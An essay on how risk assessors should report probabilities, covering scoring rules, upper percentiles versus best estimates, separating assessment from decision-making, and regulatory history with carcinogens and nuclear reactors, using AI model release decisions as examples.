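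Organisations can also use proper scoring rules to emphasise the decisions that matter most to them. Mark Schervish proved in 1989 that such rules add up the costs of bad decisions over all thresholds, with a weight for each threshold. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2004) notes that the Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The logarithmic score puts more weight on thresholds near 0% and 100%. It gives a threshold of 1% about 25 times the weight of a threshold of 50%, by the formula in *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026). *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) recommends averaging only over thresholds that could plausibly apply. An organisation worried about catastrophes could concentrate the weight on thresholds below 5%, and its assessors would still have no reason to exaggerate.

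The choice of weights matters because forecasts with a good average score can still lead to bad decisions at a particular threshold. *Probability Contracts* (2026) tested averaging two probabilities that a language model gives for the same event. Averaging can't worsen the expected Brier score compared with picking one of the two at random, yet it led to higher-cost decisions in 3 of 20 combinations of model and cost.

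Proper scoring rules guarantee honesty only from a risk-neutral assessor, meaning one who cares only about the average penalty, as *Incentive-Compatible Elicitation of Quantiles* (2016) notes. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) calculates the best report for someone who minds only penalties above a certain size. If that person believes an event has a 20% chance, their best report is about 35%, which reduces their penalty if the event happens. An assessor who fears blame after a disaster has a similar reason to exaggerate small risks.

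Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025) show in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* that proper rules, which all favour the correct forecast over any other, can disagree about which of two wrong forecasts is better. If one forecaster states twice the correct spread of possible values and another states half, the logarithmic score ranks the first higher for bell-curve forecasts, while another popular rule ranks the second higher. Among the leading forecasters of COVID deaths, changing the rule moved one from sixth place to second. Buchweitz and colleagues add that proper rules are strictly guaranteed to reward honesty only when forecasters know the correct probabilities. That seems too pessimistic about a forecaster's own incentives, since someone who is unsure of the probabilities and averages over the possibilities still expects the best score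 from reporting that average. But an organisation choosing between imperfect assessors may unintentionally favour the more cautious or the more confident ones.

### How the best estimate accounts for doubt

The average probability of an attack, rather than its 90th percentile, is the relevant number for deciding whether to take a precaution. The costs come from the attack and the precaution, and only the average probability affects how they compare. The staffing example called for the 90th percentile because the company loses money for each conversation its forecast misses.

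Suppose an assessor has a model of how an attack might happen and is 90% sure that it is right. If it is right, the risk is 0.1%. If it is wrong, the risk is 10%. The best estimate is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 10% = 0.09% + 1% = 1.09%

The 1.09% figure is almost eleven times the most likely value, 0.1%, whereas doubt about the tests only doubled the figure in the earlier case of the 2% estimate. Allowing for the doubt changes the decision for a company with a C of 1 and an L of 100. Its threshold is 1%, so it should take the precaution at 1.09% but not at 0.1%.

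More than nine-tenths of the 1.09% comes from the possibility that the model is wrong, which the assessor thinks unlikely. If the chance of that were 5%, the best estimate would be about 0.6%, and if it were 20%, about 2.1%. Assessors should therefore spend much of their effort estimating how likely their model is to be wrong. Refining the 0.1% would hardly matter, since even doubling it would add only 0.09 percentage points. A decision-maker who raises the 1.09% because the model might be wrong is counting the same doubt twice.

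In this example, the 80th percentile of the risk is 0.1%, less than a tenth of the best estimate, and the 95th percentile is 10%. An assessor who reported the 80th percentile to be conservative would report a number that is far too low. This can happen whenever most of the danger comes from an unlikely possibility, as it often does with catastrophes.

### When a decision-maker might still want an upper percentile

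Some people dislike not knowing the odds, even when the average odds are the same, which economists call ambiguity aversion. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment, many people would rather bet on drawing a red ball from an urn of 50 red and 50 black balls than from an urn with an unknown mixture, although they have no reason to think either colour is more likely in the second urn. An executive who feels this way about AI might act on the worst plausible figure. If the threshold for taking the precaution is 5%, that executive would take it because the risk could be 10%, even though the best estimate is 1.09%.

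The executive would be paying 1 to avoid an average loss of about 0.22, which looks like a mistake if the 90% and 10% are reliable. But those weights are a judgement, and someone who doubts them has less reason to trust the average. Appendix material in the National Academies report *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994) makes a related case for conservatism, arguing that because uncertainty makes some errors inevitable, society can deliberately prefer errors that waste money to errors that lead to deaths. This preference is coherent and goes beyond the decision threshold, which already accounts for how much people value lives relative to money. However, it is a preference about what to do, and readers may hold it to different degrees.

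Economists have also built caution directly into probabilities. Christoffersen and Diebold describe work by Hansen, Sargent and Tallarini in which cautious people make decisions as though they had distorted the odds. This gives some mathematical support for conservative probabilities. But the distortion depends on each decision-maker's preferences, so an assessor can't calculate one version that suits everybody.

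Acting on upper percentiles also directs money towards the risks people understand least. Suppose a government can reduce only one of two risks, which would do equal harm. The first has a well-established probability of 2%, and the second has a best estimate of 1.09% and a 95th percentile of 10%. Ranking by the 95th percentile would prioritise the second risk, although the first is nearly twice as likely to happen. In *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, the blogger titotal (2026) warns that even rankings of ordinary estimates tend to favour uncertain risks. Risks often top a list partly because random errors raised their estimates, and the most uncertain risks have the largest errors. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse, and using upper percentiles would make it worse.

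Irreversible harm provides a stronger reason to look beyond the average. If a company can't withdraw a model before it does damage, it has to learn about the risk before release instead of from experience. Suppose the precaution costs 1 and the loss would be 20. At an average risk of 1.09%, the company should skip the precaution and accept an average loss of 0.218. Now suppose a further test could show whether the risk is 0.1% or 10%. The company would take the precaution only if the risk were 10%, and its average cost would fall to 0.118, so the test is worth up to 0.1. If the risk were known to be 1.09%, the same test would be worth nothing. The company therefore has to know that the risk could be 10% to see that the test is worth paying for, but it doesn't have to act as if the risk were 10%.

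The upper figure also matters when the same doubt applies to many decisions. Suppose a regulator approves 100 models, each with a best estimate of 1.09%, so the expected number of disasters is about one. If the doubt about each model is independent of the others, there will probably be between none and three. But if all the estimates depend on one testing method, there is a 10% chance that the method is wrong and about ten disasters will follow. A society that could recover from one disaster but not from ten should care a great deal about that possibility, which the average for a single model doesn't show.

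Decision-makers may also want a higher number because they don't trust the assessor. Wilks describes meteorologist Edward Epstein's 1966 method for combining a forecaster's stated probability with their record. Suppose a reader gives an assessor's 2% forecasts as much weight as 100 past cases, then sees harm follow 6 of the next 100 such forecasts. The reader should now take "2%" to mean (2 + 6) / 200, or 4%. The reader has used the assessor's record to correct the best estimate, and would have lowered it if the assessor had been exaggerating.

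Without such a record, readers have to judge how much the assessor's interests have affected the figure. Asking the same assessor for a 95th percentile may not help much, because someone willing to understate the best estimate can understate the percentile too.

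## Should the assessor or the decision maker apply the caution?

A precaution against an unlikely disaster can be worth taking if the disaster would do much more harm than the precaution. The assessor can apply this caution by reporting a higher probability than they believe, or the decision maker can apply it by setting a low threshold for acting on the assessor's best estimate. People who want to separate the two roles would have assessors describe the danger and leave all the caution to decision makers.

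### The case for separation

Whether to delay an AI model depends partly on how likely an attack is, which is a question of fact even if nobody knows the answer. It also depends on how much delay is worth accepting to avoid a death, which is a question of values. Someone who has spent years testing models knows more than most people about the likelihood, but has no special authority over the trade-off. Stoto (1982), in *What to Do When the Experts Disagree*, argues that engineers are no better than anyone else at deciding whether an industrial site is safe enough, but are better at "telling others how safe it really is". According to Wilks, the meteorologist Irving Gringorten made a similar argument in 1950, using a version of the cost-loss model to show why forecasters and decision makers should keep separate roles and how probabilities let them do so.

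People whose losses differ, like the hospital, the clinic and the shop in the earlier example, can all use the same honest estimate. So can one company at different times. Suppose an assessor inflates a figure because a two-month delay seems a minor sacrifice for safety. A year later, the company's executives consult the same figure about a similar model, when a delay would cost them ten times as much. The inflation is no longer appropriate, but nobody can remove it unless the assessor recorded how large it was.

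Executives also have to answer for the trade-off. Shareholders can dismiss an executive who delays every model, and courts can punish a company that releases a dangerous one. An assessor who inflates an estimate to 10% to secure a delay makes the trade-off for the executives, who then approve the decision without knowing the real reason for it.

### Caution applied twice

Suppose an assessor believes the risk is 2% and triples it to 6% to be safe. An executive who mistakes the 6% for a best estimate also triples it to be safe, and acts on 18%, nine times what the assessor believes.

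If a delay causes a loss of 1 and an attack would cause a loss of 10, the company should delay only when the probability of an attack is above 10%. At 2%, the average loss from releasing the model is 0.2, so a delay would cause five times the loss it prevents. At 6%, the company would still release the model, so neither the assessor's caution nor the decision maker's would have changed the decision alone. Together they cause a delay that neither person would have chosen with full information.

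The executive's tripling has the same effect as lowering the threshold from 10% to about 3.3%, which may be a deliberate choice. But because the assessor has already tripled the figure, the executive is unknowingly delaying every model with a risk above 1.1%. If a tester further down the chain had also tripled the figure, the executive would be acting on 54%. A fourth tripling would give 162%, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 100%.

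Stoto warns that conservative estimates "tend to cascade" in this way, and that an honest decision maker will either be misled or have to correct for an unknown amount of caution. But an executive who suspects that estimates have been tripled might divide every figure by three, and would then treat an uninflated 2% as 0.67%. An assessor who expects this has a reason to inflate the next figure even more.

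Supporters of conservative estimates can reply that the problem is hiding the caution, and that an assessor could write "6%, tripled for safety". That would prevent the double counting, but the executive could then work out that the best estimate is 2% and may as well start from that figure.

### The Red Book

By the early 1980s, American regulators had been through bitter disputes over saccharin, asbestos, formaldehyde and other suspected causes of cancer. Congress called for a study of how agencies assessed such risks, which led to the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), known to regulators as the Red Book. Its committee defined risk assessment as using the facts to work out how exposure to a hazard affects health, and risk management as choosing what to do about the hazard, taking social, economic and political concerns into account.

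The committee urged agencies to maintain a "clear conceptual distinction" between the two. It warned that if people thought economic or political concerns had influenced the science, the assessment would lose credibility and the decision might lose legitimacy, even if they were wrong. The Environmental Protection Agency endorsed the distinction in 1984 and later relied on it when writing guidelines, according to EPA (2015).

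But the committee also conceded that no assessment can be completely free of policy. Its chapter *The Nature of Risk Assessment* lists 25 points at which an assessor may have to choose between plausible methods when deciding whether a chemical causes cancer, and 13 more when relating the dose to the harm. For example, assessors have to decide whether benign tumours count as evidence of cancer, and whether to extrapolate from a best estimate or an upper limit. These choices can change the result a great deal. When an earlier study estimated the dose of one chemical that would give cancer to one rat in a million, one mathematical model gave 0.03 parts per billion and another gave 2.7, 90 times as much.

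The committee saw that an assessor who wanted to protect the public could choose the most cautious option wherever the science left a gap. An agency could also choose cautious methods for chemicals it wanted to regulate and lenient ones for the rest. A scientist might sincerely see such a choice as a scientific judgement while an official saw it as policy.

To limit this, the National Research Council committee recommended that agencies set their methods in advance, in "inference guidelines", and allow exceptions where the evidence justified them. It also wanted agencies to publish a written assessment before each important decision, including decisions not to regulate. The assessment would separate the scientific reasons from the policy reasons, and independent scientists would review it. An AI company could do something similar by deciding before a test how to count a run in which a tester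 gave the model a hint. The rule might be cautious, but readers would know that, and nobody could change it after seeing the results.

The committee didn't recommend moving assessors into a separate organisation. It found no clear evidence that separating the staffs reduced the influence of policy on assessments, and it thought the two staffs needed to talk. Assessors have to know which options are under consideration, and decision makers have to know how good the evidence is. The National Research Council's sequel, *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994), added a second approach that was "less linear and more interactive".

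Separating the two roles can also leave the decision maker's part undone. Brown and Goble (1990), in *The Role of Scientists in Risk Assessment*, describe a federal task force that advised in the 1970s on emergency plans for nuclear accidents. A major study of accident probabilities was available, but the task force declined to base its advice on risk, partly because that might mean deciding how much risk was acceptable, which it considered outside its job. It recommended planning zones extending 10 and 50 miles from each reactor. The regulations that followed never stated how much protection the plans should provide, and many of the plans read like checklists.

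Brown and Goble nevertheless support the separation for analysing the evidence, which they think is the only part of an assessment that can be free of values. The other parts are setting the scope and interpreting the results. The scope can matter more than any multiplier. In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency estimated the cancer risk from eating food treated with the pesticide EDB, breathing it in at work and touching contaminated machinery, but left out groundwater. Three years later, alarming amounts of EDB turned up in groundwater in Georgia, Florida, California and Hawaii, and the agency suspended its use on soil. Tripling the 1980 estimates would not have led anyone to test the wells. Similarly, if a company never studied cyberattacks, inflating its estimate of the risk of biological attacks won't make up for the omission.

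### Does reporting a probability avoid value judgements?

Philosophers were debating the role of values in science well before the Red Book. According to Douglas's *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, many had hoped to keep values out of the justification of scientific claims, even if personal and cultural influences affected how scientists came up with them.

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists can't leave all value judgments to decision makers. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner's example was that we should demand more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Likewise, an AI company should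 demand more evidence that a model can't help build a biological weapon than that it can't write poetry.

Jeffrey (1956) replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses without accepting or rejecting them. Suppose a scientist has tested a sample from a batch of polio vaccine and has to say whether the batch is free of live virus. A doctor wants to give the vaccine to children, and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. The evidence might be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children, so no single verdict suits both. If the scientist applied the strictest standard to everyone, the vet would throw away vaccine that was good enough for the monkeys. If the scientist reports a probability instead, the doctor and the vet can each decide whether to use the batch.

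AI companies face the same problem when they use one assessment to decide both whether to release a model to the public and whether to give it to a few vetted vaccine researchers. A verdict of "too dangerous" might be right for the public but wrong for the researchers.

Rudner had anticipated this reply in his 1953 paper. He argued that a scientist who determines that the probability is 2% has accepted the hypothesis that it is 2%, which again requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities. But he counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his own view, and admitted that these difficulties might be fatal to it. Even then, he added, they wouldn't show that scientists should accept hypotheses.

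Rudner is right that an assessor who writes 2% has made choices that depend on how harmful an error would be. For example, the assessor had to decide when to stop testing, and an extra month of tests is more worthwhile if a mistake could kill thousands of people. But this is a reason to work harder on the estimate, not to raise it. After the extra month, the assessor can still report whatever they then believe.

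Isaac Levi defended scientists in a different way in *Must the Scientist Make Value Judgments?* (1960). He agreed that scientists accept hypotheses, but argued that they can do so by their profession's shared standards, without applying their own views about practical consequences. AI testers could agree to report that a model helps novices only if the result is statistically significant at the 5% level. Suppose 5 of 10 novices complete a task with the model and 2 of 10 complete it without. If the model made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in its favour about 17% of the time. The testers would therefore report no significant effect, even though the novices with the model succeeded two and a half times as often. A shared standard keeps individual testers from setting their own thresholds, but whoever chose the 5% level decided how to balance false alarms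 against missed dangers.

### An ambiguous test run

In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument by showing that the consequences of error matter long before a scientist reaches a conclusion. Inductive risk is the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim. In one of her examples, from research on whether dioxin causes cancer, pathologists looked at the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting the doubtful slides as tumours makes dioxin look more dangerous than counting them as healthy.

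An ambiguous test of an AI model poses the same problem. Suppose a model attempts a task 20 times, and its developer's capability threshold is a success rate of 30%. The model clearly succeeds 3 times and clearly fails 13 times. In the other 4 runs it finishes the task, but only after a tester points out a mistake that it might have noticed on its own. The success rate is 15% if the assessor counts those runs as failures, but if they count as successes, it is 35% and the developer has to add safeguards.

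Under Jeffrey's approach, the assessor would give each ambiguous run a probability of success. If the assessor thinks the model would have detected half of the mistakes, the estimated success rate is 5 in 20, or 25%. The assessor can also report all three counts, so that readers can treat the ambiguous runs as successes if they want.

This still leaves some judgements to the assessor. Before reporting 13 clear failures, someone had to read the transcripts and decide what counts as a hint and what counts as finishing the task. Nobody can attach a probability to every small decision like this, so Douglas is right that assessors sometimes have to choose which error to risk. But they can go with whatever seems more likely in each case, and some of their errors will then cancel out. If they lean towards danger every time instead, the caution will build up, as it did with the five assessors who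 each slightly overstated one step of an attack. A second person who doesn't know the threshold could check the grading of the closest cases.

In later work, Douglas allowed the consequences of error to affect how much evidence a scientist requires, but not to serve as a reason to believe a claim. On this view, an assessor might count a doubtful run as a success because missing a danger would be worse than raising a false alarm. The view gives little support to an assessor who has weighed the evidence and believes the probability is 2% but reports 10%.

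Katie Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012) that scientists advising on policy can't always choose the form in which they report their beliefs. If a company's policy allows only "low", "medium" and "high" risk, and "medium" begins at 2%, an assessor who believes the risk is about 2% but can't be more precise has to choose between "low" and "medium", and can reasonably consider which mistake would be worse. Steele also revives Rudner's point about probabilities by distinguishing private decisions from public ones. Even if assessors don't choose what they believe, their choice of what to publish has consequences.

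The company could avoid much of this problem by letting assessors report the number along with the word. It could also say in its policy which word to use in borderline cases, so that the people responsible for the trade-off make the value judgement.

Gregor Betz argued in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013) that scientists can avoid such judgements by hedging their claims until practically no doubt remains. An assessor who isn't sure that a model is dangerous can still be sure that it succeeded 3 times without help and 4 times with some help, and can report that without weighing the consequences of being wrong.

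Betz's method works better for the test results than for the final probability. An assessor can nearly always avoid error by giving a wider range, but a risk "between 0.01% and 30%" is compatible with almost any decision. The assessor therefore has to judge how narrow a range readers need, but that judgement doesn't require shifting the range towards danger. People can agree with most of what Rudner, Douglas and Steele say about judgements in science and still want the assessor to publish the 2%.

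### Can assessors rely on decision makers?

Decision makers may not apply the caution. Some executives may read 2% as "no", but the assessor can add what the number implies, for example "2%, twice the level at which our policy requires a delay". Assessors can also recommend a delay, as long as they keep the recommendation separate from the estimate. Brown and Goble describe a case from the 1980s in which a company asked to test genetically modified bacteria outdoors. Scientists at two government agencies assessed the risks and then advised their superiors to allow the test.

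Other decision makers misread the figure. Stoto compared three assessments of a proposed terminal for liquefied natural gas at Point Conception, California. One put the yearly risk of death for people living near the site at up to one in 14 million. Another put the yearly chance of an accident with ten or more casualties at about one in 100 million. These figures measure different things, but a reader could easily conclude that the second assessment found less danger. Inflating both figures would not have prevented that mistake. Stoto recommends that experts agree beforehand on what they will measure and give a best guess with a range, such as ten expected deaths a year and a 90% chance that the true figure is between one and a hundred.

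The problem is harder when the same company assesses the risk and makes the decision. Stoto observes that experts like to please their clients, and that some assessors who distrust decision makers raise their estimates "for the good of society". The Red Book's finding that separate staffs made no clear difference is little reassurance here, because it came from government agencies that regulate chemicals. Unlike those agencies, AI companies sell the products they assess, which puts pressure on their assessors.

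Inflating the estimate is a poor defence against that pressure, because the company can push down an inflated figure too. Independent assessments are more useful because they show where people disagree. At Point Conception, the terminal company's consultants estimated a much lower chance of a ship collision than the federal regulators did. But the consultants assumed a 10% chance that each person inside a gas cloud would ignite it, while the regulators assumed 0.25%. No single multiplier could have corrected both figures. The disagreement about collisions affected the results most, which showed that collision risk needed more research.

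The best argument for letting assessors add caution is that a company may not bear most of the harm its model could do. Suppose the company would lose 1 from a delay and 20 from an attack, and everyone else would lose 180 from the attack. A delay is worthwhile for the company if the risk of an attack is above 1 / 20, or 5%, but for society as a whole if it is above 1 / 200, or 0.5%. If the assessor honestly reports a 2% risk, the company releases the model, even though the average loss to society is 4 from a release and 1 from a delay. If the assessor tripled the figure to 6%, the company would delay and society would be better off.

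But tripling works here only because of the numbers. If the honest estimate were 1%, the assessor would report 3% and the company would still release a model it should delay. To match society's threshold, the assessor would have to multiply every estimate by ten, and the company could divide by ten once it noticed. Changing the threshold would be more reliable. A regulator could require a delay whenever the risk is above 0.5%, or the law could make the company pay for the full 200 of harm, assuming it had the money. Either rule would make the company responsible for the danger to other people, but would still need an estimate that the company hadn't pushed down.

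## What happened when regulators used deliberately high estimates?

By the mid-1980s, American agencies that regulated cancer-causing chemicals routinely used conservative risk estimates. The Environmental Protection Agency's 1986 guidelines called for a "plausible upper bound", a figure the true risk would almost certainly not exceed. According to *The Perils of Prudence* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1986), the officials who decided what to regulate usually saw only this figure, without a best estimate or a range. Most of them knew it was an upper bound, but far fewer knew how conservative it was.

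The agency had a reason to lean toward high estimates. The National Academies' *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* describes Talbot Page's 1978 argument that wrongly clearing a dangerous substance usually harms society far more than regulating a harmless one. Page concluded that reasonable doubt about safety could justify action. But his argument supports setting a low threshold for action rather than raising the risk estimate itself.

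### How the agency built an upper bound

Regulators were usually concerned with lifetime cancer risks of 1 in 10,000 or less, which are hard to detect even in a very large group of people. So scientists gave large doses to rats and mice, or studied heavily exposed workers, and estimated what much smaller doses would do. The evidence allowed several ways of making this estimate, and the agency generally chose the one that gave the highest risk.

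Its assessors used results from the most sensitive species, strain and sex of animal, and counted benign tumours as well as malignant ones. They converted animal doses to human doses by body surface area instead of weight. They assumed that risk is proportional to dose at low levels, whereas in most other models risk falls faster than dose. They also used the steepest low-dose slope consistent with the data at 95% confidence, instead of the best-fitting slope.

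Assessors also used high estimates of exposure, often imagining a person who spent 24 hours a day for 70 years at the most polluted spot. Belzer (1991), in *The Peril and Promise of Risk Assessment*, gives the example of drinking water. Assessors assumed that people drank two litres of tap water a day from one contaminated source for 70 years, but the average adult drank less than 0.7 litres a day, spent more than half of their waking hours away from home and stayed at one address for nine years. Belzer was an economist at the White House budget office, which had criticised the agencies' methods.

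The table shows how much some of these choices raised the estimate. The first three figures come from Nichols and Zeckhauser and the last from Belzer.

| Cautious choice | Alternative | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Convert mouse doses by surface area | Convert by weight | About 13 times higher |
| Assume risk is proportional to dose | Assume risk falls faster than dose | Often hundreds or thousands of times higher |
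| Use the steepest slope the data allow | Use the best-fitting slope | Usually 2 or 3 times higher |
| Assume a lifetime of heavy water drinking at one address | Use average habits | More than 50 times higher |

### Why cautious inputs compound

Five slightly cautious inputs made the earlier estimate for a biological attack five times too high, and upper percentiles can do far worse. Suppose a risk is the product of four factors: the amount of a chemical released, the share that reaches people, the share they absorb and the harm per unit absorbed. The factors are independent, and each is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The 95th percentile of each factor is five times its median. An assessor who uses the 95th percentile for all four gets a risk that is

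5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625

times the median. But all four factors are unlikely to be so high at once. The true 95th percentile is easier to find with logarithms, because multiplying the factors means adding their logarithms. On a bell curve, the 95th percentile is 1.645 standard deviations above the median, so each logarithm has a standard deviation of

ln 5 / 1.645 = 0.978

The variances of independent quantities add up, so the standard deviation of the sum is √4 times as large, or 1.957. The 95th percentile of the sum is therefore 1.645 × 1.957 = 3.219 above its median. Converting back from logarithms gives

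e^3.219 = 25

The true 95th percentile of the risk is 25 times the median, and the assessor's figure is 25 times that. The real risk would exceed the assessor's figure about once in 2,000 cases instead of once in 20. The best estimate, the mean, is about 6.8 times the median, so the assessor has overstated it by a factor of 92. With n such factors, multiplying their 95th percentiles gives 5^n times the median, while the true 95th percentile is only 5^√n times the median. *A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen, 1994) calls this effect "creeping safety".

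The result depends on the factors being independent. If all four always rose and fell together, they would reach their 95th percentiles at the same time, and 625 would be correct.

Adding upper bounds can also give absurd results. When the Environmental Protection Agency classified certain wood-preserving wastes as hazardous, it published figures for each contaminant. Belzer added the upper-bound risks together and got a lifetime cancer risk of 42, or 42 cancers per person.

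### How uneven caution misranks dangers

Nichols and Zeckhauser objected mainly that the estimates exaggerated some risks more than others. If every estimate were ten times too high, officials could still tell which dangers were worst. In one of their examples, substance A is twice as dangerous as substance B, but assessors overstate A's risk by a factor of 2 and B's by a factor of 10. If A causes 20 cancers a year and B causes 10, the official estimates would be 40 and 100. An agency that could afford to control only one would choose B, and 20 people a year would get cancer instead of 10.

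Like ranking by upper percentiles, this mistake tends to favour action against the least understood dangers. Officials know how many people die in car crashes, and two estimates of the lives that air bags would save seem far apart if they differ by a factor of two, whereas estimates for carcinogens routinely differed by a factor of 100 or more. The estimate also depends on how many species are tested. If assessors always use the most sensitive species, testing another can raise the estimate but never lower it.

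Nichols and Zeckhauser's main real-world example is the agency's 1985 decision to reduce lead in petrol. The agency estimated that 150,000 fewer children would have potentially hazardous amounts of lead in their blood, and that the change might prevent 5,000 deaths a year among middle-aged men. Critics warned that it could also increase exposure to benzene, a carcinogen. Assessors had estimated benzene's risk by extrapolating from workers exposed to several hundred parts per million to a whole population exposed to a few parts per billion. For lead, however, they counted only harms that researchers had observed at or near existing levels, and their estimate for adults covered only white men aged 40 to 59.

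An official who compared the two figures directly would have underrated lead. But even the high estimate for benzene came to fewer than four cancers a year from service stations, and the agency went ahead. The case shows how uneven methods could cause a bad decision, although they didn't here.

Caution backfired in a case that Belzer describes. The agency set such low limits for certain chemicals in waste that refrigerants recovered for recycling could count as hazardous. Owners could avoid the expensive treatment rules by releasing the refrigerants into the air, which was worse for the environment. The agency soon suspended the limits for refrigerants.

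Belzer also argues that banning EDB, the pesticide found in groundwater, may have increased people's exposure to aflatoxin, a natural carcinogen from moulds that EDB helped to control. By Belzer's figures, the aflatoxin in one peanut butter sandwich was about 75 times as dangerous as the EDB in a day's food. However, Belzer gives no measurements showing that aflatoxin increased after the ban.

Nichols and Zeckhauser called it an open question whether conservative estimates had increased or reduced total risk. They cited John Morrall's review, which found that cancer regulations tended to cost much more per life saved than safety regulations. That suggests the government could have saved more lives with the same money, but it doesn't show how much of the difference came from exaggerated estimates. Some people also dread cancer more than other causes of death. Nichols and Zeckhauser proposed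 accounting for this by giving cancer deaths more weight in the decision, without changing the estimated risk.

### Were the estimates really too high?

In *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative?*, Finkel (1989) accepted that uneven caution could mislead officials, and criticised worst-case exposure assumptions that good data could easily refute. But he doubted that the final estimates were generally too high, because assessors also overlooked some risks. They commonly ignored chemicals that evaporate from hot tap water while people shower. They also assumed that people vary no more in their susceptibility to cancer than inbred laboratory rodents do.

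The National Academies' *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, an appendix to its 1994 report, adds that risk assessments omit unsuspected routes of exposure and interactions between chemicals. It also questions using the average time people live at one address to estimate exposure, since someone who moves may end up near another source of the same chemical. In response to the general argument about omissions, Belzer said that assessors had begun to include many more routes of exposure, but had made worst-case assumptions about each new one too.

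Finkel defended using the steepest slope the data allow because a small experiment can prove little. If 5 of 50 rats develop tumours, the observed rate is 10%, but Finkel argued that the true rate might be several times higher. That overstates the uncertainty in the tumour rate itself. A true rate of 20% would produce five or fewer tumours about 5% of the time, but a rate of 30% would do so less than 0.1% of the time. The result is therefore consistent with a true rate twice the observed one, which is close to the usual increase that Nichols and Zeckhauser reported.

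Finkel's better reply to the argument about compounding was that many uncertain quantities have a long upper tail, which pulls the mean far above the median. In a sample of 5,000 Pennsylvania homes, the average radon level was about 10 picocuries per litre, but only about a fifth of the homes exceeded that. According to the National Academies appendix, if the 95th percentile of each input is below its mean, multiplying the percentiles gives a result below the best estimate.

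For a lognormal factor, this happens only when the 95th percentile is more than about 220 times the median. Estimates of how much water people drink are not that uncertain. But the appendix cites a 1977 analysis that found chance variation in a typical animal test could leave a chemical's potency uncertain by five orders of magnitude, which is wide enough. The argument about compounding is therefore strong for exposure and much weaker for potency.

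The appendix also argues that officials can't easily add all the caution afterwards. Unless assessors explore the high end of the range, officials don't know what they are trying to be safe from, and multiplying every best estimate by the same safety factor would give some people too much protection and others too little. This is a good reason for assessors to report the high end, but they can still report the best estimate alongside it.

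Finkel and his critics agreed on much of the remedy. Finkel, Belzer, and Nichols and Zeckhauser all wanted assessors to report the range of possible risks and how likely each was. They disagreed more about combining rival theories. Nichols and Zeckhauser would weight each theory by its probability and act on the average. The appendix warns that averaging incompatible theories can hide the disagreement between them, and criticises the agency for appearing to compromise between two theories about dioxin. Assessors can keep the disagreement visible by publishing each theory and its weight alongside the average.

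### Comparing the estimates with later evidence

Finkel reports that about two dozen substances, including cigarette smoke, vinyl chloride and chromium, had good enough data from both animals and humans for researchers to check some of the agency's methods against cancer rates in people. One research group found that, on average, conservative methods of extrapolating from animals agreed fairly well with the potency observed in people. Harvard researchers found that assuming risk is proportional to dose was not unduly cautious on average either. For many chemicals, the best-fitting curve was steeper at low doses than at high ones. Other studies found that models of how pollution spreads often underestimated it, especially over complicated terrain.

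These results count against the claim that every step exaggerated the risk. But Finkel's examples are all well-established causes of human cancer, so they can't show how often the same methods overestimated the risk of harmless substances. Agreement on average also doesn't answer Nichols and Zeckhauser's main objection, because some estimates could be far too high and others far too low.

Better exposure data sometimes greatly reduced an estimate. In one pesticide review, the agency lowered its upper bound by a factor of 100 after replacing assumptions with measurements. Revisions could also remove too much caution. The agency cut its estimate for the solvent methylene chloride by a factor of 9, but government researchers calculated that a true 95th percentile for its potency might have been 1.5 times the original estimate.

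Some of the critics' numbers were probably exaggerated. Belzer says the upper bound for perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, was about 35,000 times the expected value, but Nichols and Zeckhauser give 35,000 as the ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest. Belzer's figure makes sense only if the highest estimate had almost no chance of being right, because even a 1% chance would make the expected value at least a hundredth of that estimate.

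### How nuclear regulators moved to best estimates

Metal tubes called cladding surround the fuel in most nuclear reactors, and water flowing past them carries away the heat. If a large pipe breaks and the water escapes, an emergency system has to cool the fuel before the cladding overheats. In 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated American reactors, began requiring companies to use deliberately cautious methods, listed in Appendix K of its rules, to calculate how hot the cladding would get. The calculated temperature was not allowed to exceed 2,200°F.

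In 1988 its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, allowed realistic calculations as an alternative. It explained in the Federal Register (1988) that research since 1974 had shown that real temperatures would be much lower than the cautious methods predicted. The exaggeration was limiting the power of some reactors, and a 5% increase in power could save between $18 million and $127 million per plant. It also limited engineers' ability to protect the reactor vessel from neutrons, which weaken it, by rearranging the fuel, so caution about one accident could make another more likely.

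A company that chooses the realistic method has to compare its model with experiments, estimate the result's uncertainty and show a high probability of staying within the limits. The Commission accepted the 95th percentile as high enough. Suppose a company's best estimate of the peak temperature is 1,500°F and its 95th percentile is 1,800°F. The design passes with 400 degrees to spare, and the regulator can see how much of the margin comes from uncertainty. The percentile applies to the final temperature rather than to each input, which avoids the compounding in the chemical estimates.

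The Commission kept the 2,200°F limit, which it considered conservative in itself. It also kept limits on how much of the cladding could oxidise and how much hydrogen the reaction could produce, and still required companies to analyse the most severe pipe breaks. But it declined to add a further fixed margin, because that would have defeated the purpose of making the calculation realistic.

One critic argued that there was nothing wrong with large margins and that the Commission only wanted to save money. The Commission replied that large margins had "served the public well in 1974", when nobody knew how well the cooling systems would work. But it said that keeping them after the uncertainty had shrunk could divert resources from other safety improvements.

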